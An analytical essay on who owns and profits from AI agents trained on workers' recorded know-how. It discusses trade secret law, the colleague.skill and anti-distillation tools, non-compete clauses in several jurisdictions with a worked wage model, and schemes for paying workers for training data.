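Suppose that before joining the insurer, the claims handler ran a roofing business and devised her own formula for predicting which roofs would fail in a storm. To keep the formula as a trade secret she must protect it, which is difficult if she uses it every day on a laptop that records her screen. The insurer might also infer the formula from her predictions, and the definition of improper means excludes reverse engineering. Her best protection is to list the formula in her contract as prior work and license it on stated terms. Employers' standard forms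 often have a space for such a list, but they may also give the employer a free licence to anything on it that she uses at work.

She has a much weaker claim to judgement she developed on the job. The insurer paid her to decide claims, so rules derived from those decisions are probably its information. Tacit knowledge is also hard to define precisely enough for a lawsuit. If the insurer told her about the recorder, it did not obtain her methods by improper means. Secret recording would give her a better argument, because improper means include "espionage through electronic or other means". She would still have to show that the information belonged to her.

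She can keep quiet, because no trade secret rule requires her to explain a hunch, and the insurer cannot copy an explanation she never gives. But she gains no legal right to her job by staying silent, and an American employer can usually dismiss someone who refuses to document her work.

### Colleague.skill and the tools that resist it

Chinese office workers faced this choice in 2026. On 30 March, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published colleague.skill, an open-source program that turns the records of a colleague's work into a skill file. He wrote it in four hours, according to *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026). Within days it had nearly 15,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). Zhou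 wanted to preserve a team's knowledge when somebody leaves.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns records of a person's work into instructions for an AI agent. A user supplies material such as emails, documents, screenshots and chats from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk. An AI model then writes one file on how the person works, including standards and rules of thumb, and another on how the person communicates. For a software engineer, the first file might instruct an agent to check for security faults before commenting on minor ones. An agent can use either file or both. If the result seems wrong, the user types a correction such as "she would push back here", and the program saves a new version.

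The paper does not claim that a file reproduces the person, and it reports no test of how well the files do the work. The skill files that produced gains in *Work2Skill* were made from recorded demonstrations, so those gains are weak evidence for files assembled from old chats. After a colleague resigned, staff at a gaming media company in Shandong used a digital version of him, with his consent. It answered routine questions, tidied spreadsheets and prepared presentations, but a source at the company told Hou that it was not as smart as he had been.

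Other employers ask workers to write the files themselves. Industry insiders told Hou that some companies require current staff to "submit skills", and that companies rank workers by how many they have. Luo, Tang and Han, in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, describe an intern at a large technology company who had to hand over AI skill projects when her internship ended.

Within days of colleague.skill's success, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released an "anti-distillation" tool. Distillation means training a small AI model on a larger one's outputs, and people now also use the word for extracting a worker's know-how. The tool rewrites a skill file so that it looks complete but lacks the useful part. China Daily tried it on advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific, active scene and to reveal the theme through the character's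 words or decisions. The tool replaced this with "the opening can take different forms".

A similar tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers identify the judgement that is hardest to replace, so that they can keep it to themselves and hand over only standard procedures. Both tools are meant to minimise *a*, the value of the agent without the worker in the earlier wage formula.

Deng calls her tool self-defence, and workers understandably want it, but it has serious drawbacks. A worker who passes off a hollow file as complete is deceiving her employer, which gives the employer a stronger ground for dismissal than staying silent would. The tool also makes a private backup of the original file. If that backup contains the employer's secrets, the worker faces the same legal risk as the claims handler with her prompt files. A bad file can also harm other people, for example if an insurer's agent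 follows it and rejects valid claims.

The tools work only on what the worker writes, so they can't stop an employer from using screen recordings, old emails, or a complete file submitted by a colleague. An employer that suspects sabotage can also test the agent and investigate why it fails. The tools are therefore likely to delay automation more than prevent it, although a delay may be valuable to a worker negotiating her next contract. Survey evidence on how many workers would withhold what they know appears later, with the economic model.

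Chinese law has not settled who owns skill files. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, distinguishes work data, which companies may own, from the broader abilities a worker builds up over years, but a skill file contains both. Even if the law favoured workers, they would struggle to prove a violation. Yu Zehui, a lawyer who spoke to Luo and colleagues, said many companies won't admit to using a particular person's data. Workers who have resigned can no longer open the systems that would show that use.

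### Chen's "rights mirage"

*The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (Chen, 2026) is the most direct legal study of the practice so far. Yang Chen, who teaches law at City University of Hong Kong, argues that workers appear to have many rights against an employer that copies their way of working, but that these rights give them no meaningful control. He calls this a "rights mirage".

In his account, privacy law stops only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, and data protection law is uneven. Copyright and trade secret law often favour the employer. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name or likeness, rarely covers the ordinary way a worker does her job. Contract law treats her signature as consent even when she had little power to refuse.

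The claims handler's case mostly supports him, since she cannot use the general-skill rule to make the insurer delete its agent or pay her. But "mirage" understates how much the rule helps her change jobs, because it still lets her do most of her job for a competitor. That freedom helps her a lot if competitors need claims handlers, but very little if they have all rented the agent.

Chen also argues that the harms of uncontrolled copying may outweigh its savings. Workers may resist it, share less with colleagues and invest less in their skills. Copying may also reduce mobility, slow the spread of innovation, and harm people's dignity and autonomy. Some of these harms fall mainly on the employer. An insurer whose staff stop helping one another, for example, has a reason to offer better terms. It has much less reason to care if its former staff can't find work or if new ideas spread more slowly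 through the industry, so the case for regulation is strongest for those harms.

Chen would allow the practice on certain conditions: notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation, and collective governance. Notice alone would achieve little, as Meta's employees had notice but could not opt out. Individual consent has the same weakness he identifies in contract law, since a new recruit will usually sign whatever the employer gives her. Collective bargaining is more promising.

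Limiting what employers may do with recordings could deal with the problem they create for departing workers. For example, a law could forbid the insurer to sue the claims handler over know-how that it extracted from recordings of her judgement. The insurer would keep its agent and could still protect customer lists and pricing rules that it developed elsewhere. Courts would have to decide which rules came from her, but the recordings would provide much of the evidence. Such a law would be narrower than Murphy's proposal and probably easier for employers to accept.

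### Contractors who upload files from old jobs

Workers can also supply an employer's files to an AI developer. In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and the recruiting company Handshake had asked contractors to upload real assignments from current or former jobs. The companies wanted the actual document, spreadsheet or presentation rather than a summary, along with the request that led to it. OpenAI planned to compare its models' work with that of professionals. Pairs of requests and finished work can also serve as training material.

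OpenAI told the contractors to remove confidential and personal information first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool to help. Each contractor had to decide what a former employer would regard as secret. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that contractors could breach their confidentiality agreements even by sharing edited files, and that AI companies collecting such files on a large scale risked trade secret claims.

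Even if the claims handler removes the customer's name and address from a settlement worksheet before uploading it, the worksheet may still reveal a trade secret, such as how the insurer calculates payments. The insurer also owns the copyright in the worksheet. OpenAI's instruction to delete confidential material would help it argue that it did not knowingly obtain secrets. But a company that asks for files from people's old jobs has more reason to expect secrets than one that hires a competitor's engineers.

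Subject to privacy law and its own contracts, the insurer could lawfully sell the same worksheet to the same developer and keep all the money. The handler could be sued for uploading it. She can sell her general skill more safely by inventing a policyholder, a burst pipe and a plumber's invoice, and showing how she would settle the claim. A developer may pay less for an invented case than for a real one, but the work would be hers to sell unless a non-compete clause or a ban on outside work prevents it.

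## Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a rival for a time after she leaves. Trade secret law lets the claims handler use her general skill and knowledge at another insurer, but a non-compete clause can stop her from working there at all. It also affects her pay while she stays, because her employer has little reason to match an offer she can't accept.

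### How it differs from milder restrictions

A confidentiality agreement would let the handler join the rival, as long as she didn't use or reveal secrets such as the $3,000 limit. A non-solicitation clause would also let her take the job, but would bar her from approaching her old employer's customers or staff. Garden leave is a long notice period during which the employer pays a worker to stay at home, and she can't start another job until it ends.

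Employers can write a non-compete clause under another name. A contract might forbid a worker from serving her old customers even if they come to her, or take away a bonus if she joins a competitor. Washington state's new ban treats both as non-compete clauses, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). A broadly worded clause might cover work for an AI developer that sells to insurers.

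### The reasonableness test

Where non-compete clauses are legal, courts usually enforce them only if they are reasonable. The law professor Alan Hyde writes that American employers must show a legitimate interest, such as confidential information or customer relationships, and that the clause must be no wider in scope, territory and time than that interest requires. Wanting to avoid competition is not enough. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Working Paper* (2025) explains that English courts similarly ask whether the clause goes further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

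The pest-control company Rollins used a non-compete clause to bar nearly all its staff, more than 18,000 people, from working in the industry for two years within 75 miles of their old workplace. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, objected. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2026), argued in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Rollins publishes its pest-control methods online, so its technicians had few secrets to take, and that a non-solicitation clause could protect the customer lists they did see.

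By the same reasoning, a clause that kept the claims handler out of all insurance work for two years would probably fail. Her employer would have a better case for a six-month restriction if she had set the payment limits herself. But lawyers told Hyde that no type of litigation is less predictable. Some courts narrow an excessive clause instead of striking it out, so an employer risks little by writing one that is too broad.

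A non-compete clause can keep a worker in her job even if it is unenforceable, because many disputes never reach a judge. The FTC alleged that Rollins sent workers hundreds of threatening letters or sued them, and Ferguson says the workers often gave in because they couldn't afford to fight.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no national ban on non-compete clauses. In 2024 the FTC issued a rule against nearly all of them, but a Texas court blocked it that August, before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026, according to its *Regulatory Agenda*.

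The FTC now challenges employers one at a time. It announced that it had ordered the pest-control company Rollins to stop enforcing its non-compete clauses, with an exception for senior leaders, and had sent warning letters to 13 other pest-control companies. An earlier case against Gateway Services, a pet cremation company, covered about 1,800 workers, according to McDermott's *The FTC’s strategy on noncompetes*. The 2024 rule would have freed about 18% of US workers from non-competes, and these cases cover very few of them.

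State law therefore matters most. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban non-competes for employees. Washington's ban takes effect on 30 June 2027 and will also void existing agreements. Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* lists Wyoming among the states with bans, though Wyoming's 2025 law makes exceptions for executives and trade secrets. Many other states prohibit non-competes for particular professions or for people paid below a threshold.

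Virginia's new law is the most relevant to automation. For agreements made from July 2026, an employer can't enforce a non-compete clause against someone it dismisses without cause unless it pays severance or other compensation, according to Foley & Lardner's *2026 Virginia Noncompete Law* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* notes that the law doesn't specify how much severance is enough. Massachusetts has gone further since 2018 by barring enforcement against laid-off workers.

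By contrast, Florida's 2025 CHOICE Act allows non-compete clauses of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. It presumes that these clauses are enforceable unless the worker proves otherwise. In 2025, Kansas also passed a law that favours employers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Top 10 Noncompete Developments of 2025*.

About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete clause, typically lasting around six months, according to Mondaq's *Reform of Non-Compete Clauses in UK Employment Contracts Revisited*. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop these clauses from obstructing hiring by start-ups. AI companies had pressed for this. In an open letter, 20 founders called for an end to non-compete clauses, long notice periods and garden leave, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Велика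 Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). Finance and consulting groups want reform rather than abolition (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reported that the Budget later that month gave employers little further detail.

Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that British firms would respond to a ban by using more garden leave. Some surely would, but they would have to pay employees for every month of it. An insurer might keep a senior manager at home on full pay for six months, but it is unlikely to do the same for hundreds of claims handlers.

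The EU has no common rule on non-compete clauses, but some member states limit them. A German employer must pay the worker at least half of their former earnings while the clause lasts, for up to two years. Austria bans the clause for workers who earn less than a set salary.

China also sets a two-year limit and requires monthly compensation. The clause can bind only senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025). Employers have often ignored these limits. The Financial Times reviewed the cases of ten former employees of the online retailer Pinduoduo, many of them junior. It found that the company had repeatedly surveilled and then sued people who had left for rivals, according to a report in the NZ Herald.

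In 2025, China's Supreme People's Court issued stricter guidance that limits non-compete clauses to a reasonable and proportionate scope. *Top court interpretation curbs misuse of non-compete clause* (Cao, 2025) describes a recent case in which a technology company sought 1.75 million yuan from a former livestreamer, but a Beijing court refused to enforce his clause.

### What the clause does to pay and mobility

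Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed 11,505 US workers in 2014. About 18% had a non-compete clause at the time, and 38% had agreed to one at some point. Only about a tenth negotiated over it, and roughly a third first saw it after accepting the job. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) calls the idea that even high earners bargain over these clauses "largely a legal fiction".

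Oregon's 2008 ban on non-compete clauses for most hourly workers is the best-known test of a ban for lower-paid workers. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr compared these workers with similar workers in other states. They found that hourly wages rose by 2–3% on average and moves between jobs rose by 12–18%. Most hourly workers had never signed a non-compete, so the gain for those who had was probably larger. However, the ban began just as the US entered a recession, and comparisons between states may not fully remove the recession's effects.

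Hawaii banned non-compete clauses for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the ban raised mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Hawaii has a small technology industry, so this result alone is weak evidence for larger states. But Matthew Johnson, Kurt Lavetti and Michael Lipsitz found the same pattern in legal changes across the US between 1991 and 2014. Stricter enforcement lowered both earnings and mobility, including for workers just across the border in neighbouring states. It also made it harder for workers to use a tight labour market to get a raise, which is consistent with the clauses weakening their outside options.

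Michigan made the opposite change in 1985, when it began enforcing the clause, apparently by accident. Hyde describes research by Matt Marx and colleagues, who found that mobility among the state's inventors fell by 8.1%, with no increase in patents. Marx later interviewed around 60 inventors in speech recognition whose old employers had stopped them from competing. Many changed industry or went without work until the clause ran out.

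Austria is a partial exception. Samuel Young found that its ban on non-competes for lower earners had only a small effect on how often they changed jobs.

Supporters argue that the clause encourages employers to train staff and share information with them, because competitors can't then hire those staff away. Some evidence supports this. Starr found that moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with a 14% increase in training, but also with 4% lower hourly wages. Jessica Jeffers found that stricter enforcement raised investment by established firms in knowledge-intensive industries, but reduced the number of new firms. In the 2014 survey, people who learned of the clause before accepting the job earned 9.7% more than people without one and were more likely to have received training, but those who learned of it afterwards had no such advantage.

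That survey compares different people, so the higher pay may partly reflect the kind of worker who gets early notice. But it suggests that the timing of the request matters, as it probably does for consent to recording.

Even if non-compete clauses encourage investment, other rules might do so with less harm to workers. Wang (2020), in *Judicial Reward Allocation for Asymmetric Secrets*, argues that trade secret law rewards training and research more efficiently. However, Wang would include the inevitable disclosure doctrine as part of trade secret law. That doctrine kept William Redmond out of his new job at Quaker for months, much as a non-compete clause would have, though he had never signed one.

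### How the clause combines with recorded work

In the earlier wage formula, the AI agent raises *a*, what the insurer gets without the claims handler, and the clause lowers *o*, what she gets without the insurer. Suppose she could earn 6 at a rival insurer but only 2 outside insurance, in thousands of dollars a month. With y = 10, a = 3 and g = 0.5, the clause lowers her wage from 6.5 to 4.5. The table shows what happens as the agent improves.

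| Situation | *a* | *o* | What happens | Her monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, no clause | 0 | 6 | She stays | 8 |
| Clause only | 0 | 2 | She stays | 6 |
| Agent only | 3 | 6 | She stays | 6.5 |
| Agent and clause | 3 | 2 | She stays | 4.5 |
| Better agent, no clause | 5 | 6 | She joins a rival | 6 |
| Better agent and clause | 5 | 2 | She stays | 3.5 |
| Agent that can nearly match her, no clause | 9 | 6 | She joins a rival | 6 |
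| Agent that can nearly match her, and clause | 9 | 2 | She loses her job and leaves insurance | 2 |

At a = 5, the clause saves her job but cuts her income by 2.5. Without it, no wage would suit both her and the insurer, so she would move to the rival. The clause makes her willing to accept a wage low enough for the insurer to keep her. A government that looked only at employment at this insurer might think the clause had protected her from automation. It would also miss a loss to the economy, because she and the agent would together produce 11 if she moved, compared with 10 if she stays.

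The clause hurts her most once the agent replaces her. While she keeps her job at a = 3, she and the insurer share the effect of her weaker outside option, and the clause costs her 2 a month. After a dismissal she bears the whole effect and loses 4. The laws in Virginia and Massachusetts help her after a dismissal, but not while she remains employed at a lower wage.

These figures are for a clause that covers the whole period that matters to her, so they exaggerate the effect of a shorter one. If she expects to work in insurance for five more years, a one-year clause makes her outside option 2 for one year and 6 for the other four. The average is 5.2, and her wage is 6.1. But if she thinks rivals will need people like her for only two more years, the average falls to 4 and her wage to 5.5. A one-year clause therefore lowers wages more as AI shortens the useful life of a skill.

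Recording a worker's workflow also weakens the employer's argument for a non-compete clause. An insurer has less need to keep a claims handler if its AI agent has already learned some of her know-how.

The insurer could reply that her departure is now more dangerous because the rival could record her too and build its own agent. This argument has some force if she would reveal trade secrets, but a confidentiality agreement already covers those. Otherwise the insurer is objecting to competition from her general skill, and the reasonableness test doesn't protect employers from that.

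### How well freedom to move protects expertise

The right to join a rival may be the strongest protection a worker's expertise can have, partly because it is simple to use. The handler needs only another offer, and doesn't have to prove which recordings trained the agent or what they were worth. The right also covers judgement that was never recorded. In the example, removing the clause is worth $2,000 a month to her while she keeps her job at a = 3, whereas the extra-pay claim in the European example was worth at most €3,000 a year. Both cases are invented, but the gap is large enough that it would remain under quite different assumptions.

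However, an offer from a rival is worth less if the rival has a similar agent. If the insurer sells the recordings and *o* falls from 6 to 4, removing the clause adds only 1 a month to her wage, and if *o* falls to 2.5, it adds 0.25. At that point another insurer would pay her little more than she could earn outside the industry, and no change to her contract can fix that. A ban therefore helps her most before rivals have similar agents, which makes Washington's delay until mid-2027 costly for workers whose skills AI is learning now.

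The handler may still be useful to some rivals even if they can rent similar agents. A small insurer that rents one may need an experienced person to check its decisions, and might pay well for somebody who has seen where such agents fail. She could also start her own firm. If rented agents can handle the paperwork, she might need two colleagues instead of twenty, so the freedom to start a rival could become more valuable even as wages at existing insurers fall. But other handlers could rent the same agents, and competition among their firms would limit what she could charge.

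## Recorded work as labour that should be paid for

The claims handler can sell her skill elsewhere if she is free to join a rival, but that freedom doesn't compensate her for having taught the insurer's AI agent. Several scholars regard that teaching as work. They argue that a recorded worker does a task and teaches a machine to do it at the same time, but is paid only for the task.

### From data as labour to hidden wage theft

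The argument was first about people who use websites. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) objected that technology companies treat users' data as free, although users create it. In a summary for the Brookings Institution with the same title, they give the example of someone who helps to train software by tagging a friend in a photo or asking Alexa to skip a song. They blame the lack of pay partly on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. They propose data labour unions, which could call strikes and certify the quality of the data, and raise the idea of a "minimum data wage". Eric Posner and Glen Weyl made the case at greater length in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*.

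Many people find it odd to call this labour. *Is Data Labor?* (Jonker 2024) explains that we usually think of work as effortful and important, and posting a holiday photo is neither. But it argues that labour law exists because workers bargain from a weak position, and that platform users do too. The claims handler's case is stronger on both counts. She is plainly at work, and she faces an extreme monopsony, since only the insurer can record what happens on its systems.

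*AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025) extends the argument to workers but calls their data capital. The data is "captured" because employers obtain it through coercion, and "capital" because they can use or sell it. Ajunwa bases the workers' claim partly on John Locke's theory that people own what they mix their labour with. She also recognises the theory's limits, since it would require someone to measure each worker's contribution, which could divide colleagues, and the data's value is largely collective.

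Employers can object that they already own what their staff produce. Ajunwa replies that doctrines such as work made for hire cover finished products and not the process of making them. This fits the earlier finding that nobody owns a click path. But the insurer's lack of copyright in the clicks does not give the handler a right to be paid for them. Ajunwa's argument also does not apply to the handler's letters, because they are finished products.

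After Meta began recording its staff, De Stefano argued in *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training* that the employer gets both today's work and the material for automating it tomorrow, while hours and wages stay the same. He calls this "stealth wage theft" and a "hidden double shift".

The argument for paying employees has four premises:

1. A recording is worth something to the employer beyond the work it records.
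2. Some of that value comes from the worker's skill.
3. Her wage does not already pay for it.
4. An employer that receives an extra service owes extra pay.

### What filmed work sells for in India

The best evidence for the first premise comes from India, where companies buy videos of physical work to train robots. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) reports that Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai, earns 250 rupees an hour for filming herself slicing mangoes with a phone strapped to her head. Nobody pays her for the housework, so the 250 rupees pays only for teaching the robots.

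Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* reports that employees may get 250 to 450 rupees (about $2.75 to $5) an hour for filming, on top of their wages. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that Shoba Kirubakaran earns $90 a month packing aprons at a textile factory in the southern city of Karur. She works six days a week from about nine to six, which comes to around 40 cents an hour. An hour of filming can pay at least six times as much as an hour of packing.

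Kirubakaran does not appear to get that money. She had worn a camera three times when NPR's reporter told her that the footage was for training robots. NPR contrasts her with workers who sign up for an hourly fee. But factories did receive payment for taking part, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarises a Guardian investigation. At a garment factory near Delhi, HR staff said the cameras would impress clients and lead to pay rises. The tailors prised the cameras open and found recordings of their hands and voices, according to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026).

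Workers who get a supplement may receive less than the quoted rate of 250 rupees an hour. According to Policy Circle, one man in Karur irons clothes for six to eight hours with a camera on his forehead and earns about 10,000 rupees a month extra. If he wears the camera on every shift, that is roughly 50 to 65 rupees an hour.

In the US, similar footage can cost $30 an hour or more, according to eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem*. Some of the gap may reflect a need for local detail, since a robot that has learned to grip India's steel plates might smash the ceramic ones common in American kitchens. But most of it probably reflects what people could earn from other work, so a separate price for teaching doesn't guarantee that workers will be paid well for it.

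### Whether the wage already covers the teaching

An employer can reply that it has bought the worker's time and may decide how to use it. If the insurer asked the claims handler to spend a morning explaining burst pipes to a recruit, few people would expect it to pay her extra, and being recorded in the background takes even less effort from her.

I think this is a good objection to the word "labour". If pay is for time and effort, passive recording requires no extra of either. The handler gives up some of her future earnings, which makes the recording more like selling an asset than working overtime, so Ajunwa's word "capital" fits better.

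A worker who actively teaches the agent, for example by correcting its decisions or explaining her own, is performing labour. De Stefano describes an academic editor who was asked to correct the work of new "assistant editors", which turned out to be an AI system. Her fee went down, although she said the corrections could take longer than editing from scratch. If the insurer gives the handler fewer claims to make time for such teaching, her salary arguably covers it, but if it expects as many claims as before, she is doing more work for the same money.

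Economists might reply that wages will adjust, since people demand more pay for jobs with drawbacks, but this works only if the worker knows about the recording and can still negotiate. To apply the earlier wage formula, suppose she meets both conditions and a month of recordings is worth $1,000 to the insurer, which can get them only by employing her. The surplus from agreeing rises by $1,000, and her half of it adds $500 to her monthly wage without any separate payment. This adjustment wasn't available to Kirubakaran, who didn't know about the recording.

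The handler would also want compensation for the $1,500 a month she may lose once the agent is ready. The insurer has little reason to pay this compensation if her colleagues' recordings are enough to build the agent without hers.

The same reasoning limits what a legal right to extra pay can achieve. If the law required a supplement of $500 a month, the insurer could offer new recruits a base salary $500 lower. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when several US states required employers' health insurance to cover childbirth. The economist Jonathan Gruber found that the wages of the workers most likely to use this cover fell by roughly the cost of providing it. Existing staff would gain more from a supplement, because employers seldom cut salaries. So would workers on the minimum wage, whose base pay cannot legally fall.

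A third objection is that workers have always trained their successors. De Stefano answers that teaching a colleague is a human relationship, whereas hidden recording treats the worker as a tool. That may explain why people resent the recording, but scale seems a better reason to pay them for it. A recruit can settle only one claim at a time and wants her own wage, while the insurer can run a thousand copies of an agent trained on the recordings. Teaching was not always free, either. In eighteenth-century England, parents often paid a master a premium to take on an apprentice, who then also worked for him for years.

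### Whether existing wage law helps

"Wage theft" normally means an employer has withheld pay the law already requires. Recording alone rarely fits that description. The main US wage statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act, sets a minimum wage and requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week. Both rules depend on hours worked, which recording during a normal shift does not increase.

Active teaching after hours is different, because an hourly clerk who had to label recordings in the evening could claim pay for that time, and overtime if it took her past 40 hours that week. The claims handler probably couldn't, because under federal regulations insurance claims adjusters are generally exempt from overtime if they earn a high enough salary.

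She might instead argue that the insurer has received a valuable service outside her contract. American courts sometimes order payment for such services, but they usually assume that a salary covers anything close to the job. In New York, the extra work must be so distinct from an employee's duties that the employer could not reasonably expect it without extra pay. A handler might meet that test if the insurer sent her to an AI developer for a month to record explanations, but almost certainly would not if her laptop recorded her ordinary work.

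De Stefano considers constructive dismissal the most promising tool in Canada. If an employer imposes a substantial change to the job, the worker can treat herself as dismissed and claim notice pay, and sometimes severance or damages. The employer can answer that her title, salary, hours and nominal tasks have not changed. Even if she wins, she gets money for losing the job rather than for teaching the agent. In the US, where employers can dismiss most workers at will, refusing to take part is even riskier.

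He therefore wants new legislation and collective agreements. Requiring workers to train an automated system would count as a substantial change to the job if it added an unpaid function, and employers would have to recognise the contribution as work and pay for it. Legislators would need to decide whether to cover passive recording. If the law required payment only for added time, it would not cover most of what Meta collected.

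### An hourly supplement, a fee or a royalty

The form of payment matters because the handler can work an hour only once, while the insurer can copy the recording at almost no cost. Suppose the insurer records 1,600 hours of her work in a year, during which she settles 1,500 claims. It might pay her $2 an hour, $2 a claim, or a 20% royalty on the $5,000 that each buyer pays for her part of the archive.

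| Form of payment | Insurer only trains its own agent | Insurer sells one copy | Insurer sells twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly supplement | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Fee per recorded claim | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Royalty on sales | $0 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

Twenty sales at the full price is optimistic, because buyers would probably pay less for files their competitors already had. But only the royalty rises with reuse. The royalty leaves her with nothing, however, if the insurer keeps the recordings to itself, which may be the most common case. A royalty on the savings from the agent would pay her in that case, but it would require the same difficult calculation that makes extra-pay claims in Europe so hard to win.

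A supplement is easy to administer and pays the worker a definite amount now, but the rate can change. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports that vendors in a Bengaluru market who film their work for the US staffing company Instawork have complained of shifting pay.

A fee per recording encourages people to make many short, similar ones. The claims handler might rush through simple claims and avoid a disputed fire claim, even though the agent would probably learn more from it. A higher fee for rare cases would help, if the insurer could identify them in advance.

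The Indian non-profit Karya pays workers at least $5 an hour for tasks such as recording speech, and passes them the proceeds as royalties whenever it resells the data, according to TIME. Karya says that by July 2026 it had signed up more than 200,000 workers and distributed $4.42 million in wages, an average of about $22 each, though some may have done very little work. Policy Circle describes its royalties as thin. Commercial firms prefer to buy data outright, partly because it is hard to tell whose recordings contributed to a model after training.

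Karya's workers may benefit more from its hourly rates than from its royalties. Its most technical language tasks pay up to $25 an hour, according to NDTV.

Paying workers for the use of their recorded work is easier when people can recognise their contribution in the product. Ajunwa describes a 2024 agreement between the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI voice company Replica Studios. Actors receive a fee for the recording session and further payments that depend on how many lines a project uses. A game studio can count the lines spoken in an actor's voice more easily than an insurer can count the settlements in which its AI agent used one claims handler's judgement.

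All three forms also encourage people to accept recording they might otherwise refuse. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) warns that proposals to treat data as labour risk turning protections of people's dignity into something they can sell, and that those who need cash soonest would feel the most pressure. Sriramyachandra asked Dawn, "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" She is better off with the offer than without it, but she has little power to set conditions on how others use the film.

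### When payment leads to more displacement

Paying for training data might also speed up automation. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models an online platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on that work.

The model has two creators, one of high quality (q_H) and one of low quality (q_L), at opposite ends of a line. Customers are spread evenly along the line according to taste. A customer at distance *x* from the low-quality creator gets

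- q_L − P − x from buying her work,
- q_H − P − (1 − x) from buying the other creator's,
- q_AI − P_AI from the AI, which can match any taste exactly.

The platform sets the price of creators' work, *P*, and the price of AI images, P_AI. When the AI is trained on both creators' data, its quality is q_AI = q_base + (q_H + q_L)/2, where q_base is its quality without their data. Creators also bear a cost to stay on the platform, and if they leave, they take their data with them.

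Without compensation, a creator earns only from her own sales. The platform has to keep *P* low enough for the low-quality creator to sell something, or she will leave and the AI will get worse. With compensation, contributing creators split a share of the AI's revenue. This keeps the low-quality creator on the platform even if nobody buys her work, so the platform can raise *P* and steer customers towards the AI.

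The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which the creators' qualities are 0.7 and 0.4, q_base is zero, and creators receive 30% of revenue.

| | Before AI | AI, no compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the low-quality creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers of the high-quality creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers of the AI | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Price of creators' work | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
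| Price of AI images | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Low-quality creator's net income | 0.005 | 0 | 0.071 |
| High-quality creator's net income | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.081 |

When the platform pays for data, the AI takes far more of the market, even though it is no better or cheaper. Both creators still end up richer. The total gain to everyone also rises, because more customers get exactly what they want. Customers are worse off, however, because the platform charges them more. In this example the platform earns less when it pays for data (0.39) than when it doesn't (0.43), so it would pay only if the law required it to.

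The result holds only if the AI would earn nothing without the creators' data and is easy to use. In the example, the low-quality creator would regain some customers if the effort of writing a good prompt exceeded about 0.36, compared with an AI quality of 0.55. The payments must also cover her costs. An equal split does this easily, but a split by contribution might not if her data added little to the AI.

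The most important condition is that creators can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker if the platform has permanent rights to past work. An insurer normally has such control over its recordings and keeps them when the claims handler resigns, so it never had to protect her job to keep her data. Paying her would therefore remove no protection, and the model gives most employees little reason to fear that payment will cost them their jobs.

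It may apply better to the corrections that the agent needs each year. The insurer now gets these by employing the handler to settle claims. If she received a share of the agent's revenue, she might agree to leave the claims to the agent and spend a few hours a month correcting it. She would then earn more without serving customers, as the low-quality creator does.

### What happens when the teaching is done

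Payment for teaching gives workers an income while the employer still needs to record them. It can also make the employer consider which recordings it needs, since it has little reason to limit recording that is free. But a modest payment is unlikely to change the employer's decision about whether to automate the job. At $2 an hour, the claims handler would get $3,200 for a year of recordings. If the agent then replaced her, the insurer would save that much in about twelve days by no longer paying her $8,000 monthly wage, not counting the cost of running the agent.

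Making up for her losses would take a much higher rate. Suppose the insurer records her for one year, and the agent then lowers her pay by $1,500 a month for five years. She loses $90,000, or about $56 for each recorded hour, which is nearly as much as the $60 an hour she earns for the work itself. No insurer would voluntarily pay that much to someone whose colleagues could supply similar recordings.

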